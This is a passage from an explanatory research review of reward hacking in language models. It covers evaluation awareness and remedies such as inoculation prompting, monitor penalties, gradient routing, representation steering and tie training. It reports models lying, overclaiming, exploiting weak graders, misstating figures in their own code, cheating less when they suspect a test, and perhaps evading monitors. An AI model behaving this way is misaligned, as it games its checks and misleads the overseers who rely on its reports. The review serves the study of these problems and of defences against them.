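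Greater ability could also lower the rate of cheating. Results from Thaman's harder tasks and the rebound experiment suggest that a model has less to gain from cheating when it can do the work honestly.

The least reassuring possibility is that the models have become better at recognising what people check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some evidence for this, based on a few days' work that the post calls very tentative. In an unfinished benchmark of planted temptations to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On a task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous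 version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so being told about the test doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, it exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. Some of its cheating was easy to overlook. peralice at first thought the benchmark's graders had flagged honest work by mistake, then found that Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers used in its own code.

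The added line might instead have worked because a model trying to do what its developers intend could take it as a hint that they care how it completes the task. peralice has also withdrawn the post's original title, which called the model "very, very paranoid". Anthropic's analysis does suggest that awareness of testing affects its models' choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that internal signs of this awareness appeared to shape something the model did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema adds that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse. Neither finding concerns OpenAI's models, which had the lowest rates.

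### A test that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could compare a model before and after a repair, using tasks that both versions find equally hard to do honestly so that greater ability doesn't affect the comparison. Some tasks would contain the kind of flaw the developers had fixed, and others would contain unfamiliar flaws. For each kind of flaw, one copy of the model would believe that someone checks for the exploit, and another would believe that nobody does. The table shows how often the repaired model should cheat under each explanation.

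| Situation | Weaker disposition | Better graders for known exploits | Better sense of what people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw, believes someone checks | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Known flaw, believes nobody checks | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| New flaw, believes someone checks | Rarely | As often as before | Rarely |
| New flaw, believes nobody checks | Rarely | As often as before | Often |

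A real model might show a mixture of these patterns. The experimenter should also change the model's beliefs with synthetic documents, as in the contrastive experiments described earlier, because a line in the prompt can itself make a task look like a test.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic command-line tasks so that software can detect their use automatically, and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. This design can show whether a warning about known exploits also prevents ones the warning didn't anticipate. Researchers could test a model on the same tasks before and after a repair. They would also need to include accidental flaws from existing benchmarks, because a model that had only learned to recognise planted exploits would avoid those and still use the accidental ones.

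## Can training remove the general disposition?

Developers can often train away a bad habit by adding situations in which it loses reward. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would probably have learned to fetch it if the coin's position had varied across training levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* argues that this method may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward in the new situations too.

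Suppose the imaginary coding assistant's developers add 1,000 safety exercises, scored by a careful grader that rewards only honest work. An assistant with the intended goal would score 1,000, and so would a reward-seeking assistant that recognises the careful grader and works honestly under it. Because the scores are equal, training would favour neither. The developers would see perfect behaviour either way, but the reward-seeking assistant could go back to exploits under a weaker grader.

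A reward-seeking assistant loses reward when it misjudges an exercise. It can recover that reward by caring less about the grader or by predicting the grader better. Better prediction, such as learning that "exercises like this reward honesty", may be the smaller change. If training only corrects the model's beliefs in this way, its effects should not spread far beyond the exercises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues, whose safety training, described in September 2025, generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

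Some methods try to remove the disposition by acting on something other than the final score. Inoculation prompting instead tries to make the pursuit of reward harmless by changing the instructions to match what the grader rewards.

### Permission to exploit

In inoculation prompting, developers keep the flawed grader but tell the model during training to do what the grader rewards, then drop that instruction after training. If the model hard-codes an answer when developers asked for a general solution, training reinforces both hard-coding and ignoring the developers. If they instead asked for code that passes the tests by any means, hard-coding follows their instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience.

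Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*, which is that a model changes less when it already gives its training examples a higher probability. When a model learns by imitation, an example pushes the log-odds of the behaviour up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. An exploit with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so the model is under less pressure to change how it behaves everywhere.

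Researchers demonstrated the effect by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B to imitate programs that hard-code the answer to a visible test. When trained with an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and hacked less than when trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much worse.

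In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen-2-7B. Before training, it never hacked even when told to, yet the instructions still helped. This result fits the surprise explanation less well, though an instruction could make hacking more likely without making it common enough to observe.

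The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Developers also have to know about the exploit in advance, and preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

Inoculation can stop an exploit from leading to broader misalignment without removing the exploit. Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data, including reward hacks. The models still showed the narrow behaviour in those data, even when the instruction was removed. In an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks.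 Inoculation cut this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, according to *Conditional misalignment*. Anthropic has since started using inoculation to train Claude.

Inoculating earlier in training also helps partially. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that one version reduced misalignment after finetuning on risky advice, from 49 to 21 percent on similar questions and from 41 to 17 percent on different ones. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

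None of these results shows that inoculation can remove reward-seeking from a model that already has it. Such a model exploits the grader because doing so earns reward, so withdrawing permission gives it no reason to stop. The method looks more promising for keeping training from teaching a model to defy its developers.

### Penalties, filters and removable parts

*Steering RL Training* compares inoculation with two more direct methods during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, could earn reward by solving programming problems or by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. At first, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts. Without any intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps and eventually exploited it 79 percent of the time.

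In some runs, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward of any attempt that a monitor flagged as an exploit. In others, they left flagged attempts out of training. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about zero and filtering kept it at 0.9 percent. Models trained either way solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Hacking rose gradually under filtering because the monitor flagged rewritten tests only when they let a wrong solution pass. The model could still earn reward when it rewrote the tests alongside a correct solution, and it did this more often as training went on.

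Monitors that made mistakes gave less consistent protection. With a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three penalty runs, and hacking averaged 15 percent across the three. A classifier reading the model's internal activity was right only about 80 percent of the time, yet penalties based on it prevented hacking in every run. The researchers suggest it may have detected early signs of hacking. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four filtering runs but in only one penalty run. However, inaccurate monitors also penalized honest code, and the models learned less programming.

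A penalty can also be too small. The researchers set it equal to the reward for a correct solution, so a detected exploit earned about as much as a wrong answer. If a monitor misses one exploit in ten, exploits still earn 0.1 more than wrong answers on average, which is enough to make them attractive on problems the model solves honestly only 5 percent of the time.

Inoculation protected models only modestly and inconsistently in this set-up. Some models rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, while others had almost fully learned to hack. The most protective instruction also reduced programming performance the most. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper on the same project, adds a medical chat environment that partly rewarded sycophancy. It likewise emphasises how much the results varied between runs.

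These experiments show that developers can stop a model from learning a known exploit. The researchers changed the name of the test function to check for memorisation, but they did not test the models on unrelated flaws. A monitor that affects reward is also part of the grader, so a reward-seeking model could learn to predict it. In the runs where hacking became established, the monitors became about 16 percentage points less accurate during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer, and the language model acting as monitor was worse at judging long answers. There were too few runs to show that the models had learned to evade their monitors.

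*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) presents GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn to hack but tries to confine what it learns to an add-on that developers can remove afterwards. Training still rewards exploits, so the model has less to gain from hiding them. In one case, the model used a trivial-test exploit in up to 38 percent of attempts with the add-on in place, and removing the add-on brought all kinds of hacking close to zero. Penalties and filtering on the same tasks removed the hacking that the monitor could detect but left a lot that it could not.

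What the add-on learned sometimes transferred to other kinds of reward hacking in other environments. That transfer is a more direct sign that the method had captured something general than a lower hacking rate would be. But it was not consistent, and a model might also store some of its knowledge about graders outside the add-on.

### Changing what happens inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal whether it is seeking reward or pursuing the intended goal when its behaviour can't. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a number puzzle in which a model can earn full reward by peeking at a forbidden file or learning a pattern in the answers. The researchers identified a direction in the model's activity associated with the unwanted behaviour and lowered the reward when the activity moved in that direction.

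Peeking fell to at most 0.4 percent of attempts. Models scored on their own activity solved 48 to 60 percent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 71 percent when the score came from the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it read the answers. Training can change the frozen copy's activity only through what the model writes, so the model has fewer ways to evade detection. The suppression also transferred to chess, whereas removing the forbidden attempts from training did not reliably prevent hacking.

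Other methods adjust a trained model's internal activity as it runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found that adjustments derived from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other areas, without a significant loss of ability. But the adjustment has to be applied whenever the model runs, and *From Rebound to Remedy* reports that building this kind of adjustment into training suppressed hacking more robustly.

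The transfer between areas is encouraging, but these directions represent hacking or peeking, not the grader. A model could stop peeking at files but still choose its actions by what it thinks will score well. Anthropic's experiment on suppressing thoughts of grading, described earlier, addressed this more directly, but it mainly changed how the model presented its work. Researchers could run the contrastive belief test before and after one of these treatments to see whether the model still follows its grader's preferences.

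### Training on equally good answers

Tie training, introduced in 2026, is meant to make a model indifferent to features that should not matter. It uses preference data, which consists of comparisons between pairs of answers. Better answers often look more impressive too, so a model can learn to value impressiveness. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves for a simplified model that this generally happens even when every comparison favors the better answer, and that more data of the same kind does not fix it.

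They therefore add ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways, and label each answer the winner half the time. For one such pair, the average training loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is how strongly training has shifted the model towards the first answer over the second, and σ converts m into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when m is zero.

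Suppose the coding assistant has written two equally accurate closing reports and prefers the more impressive one with probability 0.88 (m = 2). Training pushes m up by 0.12 when the label agrees with this preference and down by 0.88 when it disagrees. If agreement and disagreement are equally likely, the average push is −0.38, so the preference for impressive reports shrinks. Training on this pair doesn't affect a preference for accuracy, because the reports are equally accurate.

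*tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between hotels. In the training data, the better hotel nearly always had higher values for irrelevant details too, such as street number and lobby size. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the test data kept, removed or reversed that relationship.

| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
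|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Developers don't have to list the irrelevant features, as long as some ties happen to differ in them. They also don't need every tie. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent, and that training on only the most useful ties gives a similar benefit.

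Someone still has to judge that two answers are equally good. A reader of the post objected that developers often know only which answers look good. The reply was that a careful judge can supply ties that stop a model from relying on what fools a hasty judge, but these ties cannot improve the model in ways the careful judge cannot see.

Tie training might also leave a reward-seeking model unchanged. If the model predicts that the grader will rate two answers equally, it doesn't prefer either one, so training has no preference to shrink. Tie training therefore seems better suited to reducing a drive for apparent success than a drive that accurately tracks a particular grader. No version has been tested for reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks either, where equally scored answers have no advantage over each other and so the model learns nothing from them.

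### What remedies can leave behind

A model that passes its tests after one of these treatments may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code.

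Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better but did not remove the effect. After 10,000 such examples, a model first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when the coding prompt was used.

An inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. In the format used for those answers, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. Most models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did when it was restored. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes had the same effect.

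These experiments used imitation, and reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers from its own inoculated responses, restoring the instruction produced misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent when it learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. Learning from its own responses and including written reasoning both make training more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may help explain why inoculation worked well there. Anthropic also tried adding the permission to finished transcripts and training on those, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

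*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests another repair, in which researchers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it does when the prompt is absent. Developers would still have to find out which other prompts act as triggers. For a coding assistant, the most likely triggers are signs that it is working on a graded programming task, and standard chat tests don't include those signs.

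This kind of trigger is not by itself evidence of reward-seeking, because the model may misbehave whenever it sees the cue, whether or not that would score well.

### If only local quirks had formed

If a model had only local quirks, its developers could do without several of these methods. Correcting the grader or penalising each known exploit should usually be enough, because no general strategy would remain to lead the model to another exploit. Developers would not need to suppress the model's representation of its grader, test its beliefs about what the grader rewards, or use inoculation to stop cheating from spreading into lies and sabotage. Inoculation could still be an easy way to avoid teaching a known exploit when the grader is hard to fix.

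Tie training would be useful even if a model had only separate quirks, since it is designed to weaken quirks such as a tendency toward long or flattering answers. Its success therefore does not show that the model had a general disposition. The removable add-on is more informative, because if the model had only separate quirks, an add-on that learned one kind of hack should not affect hacks in other environments.
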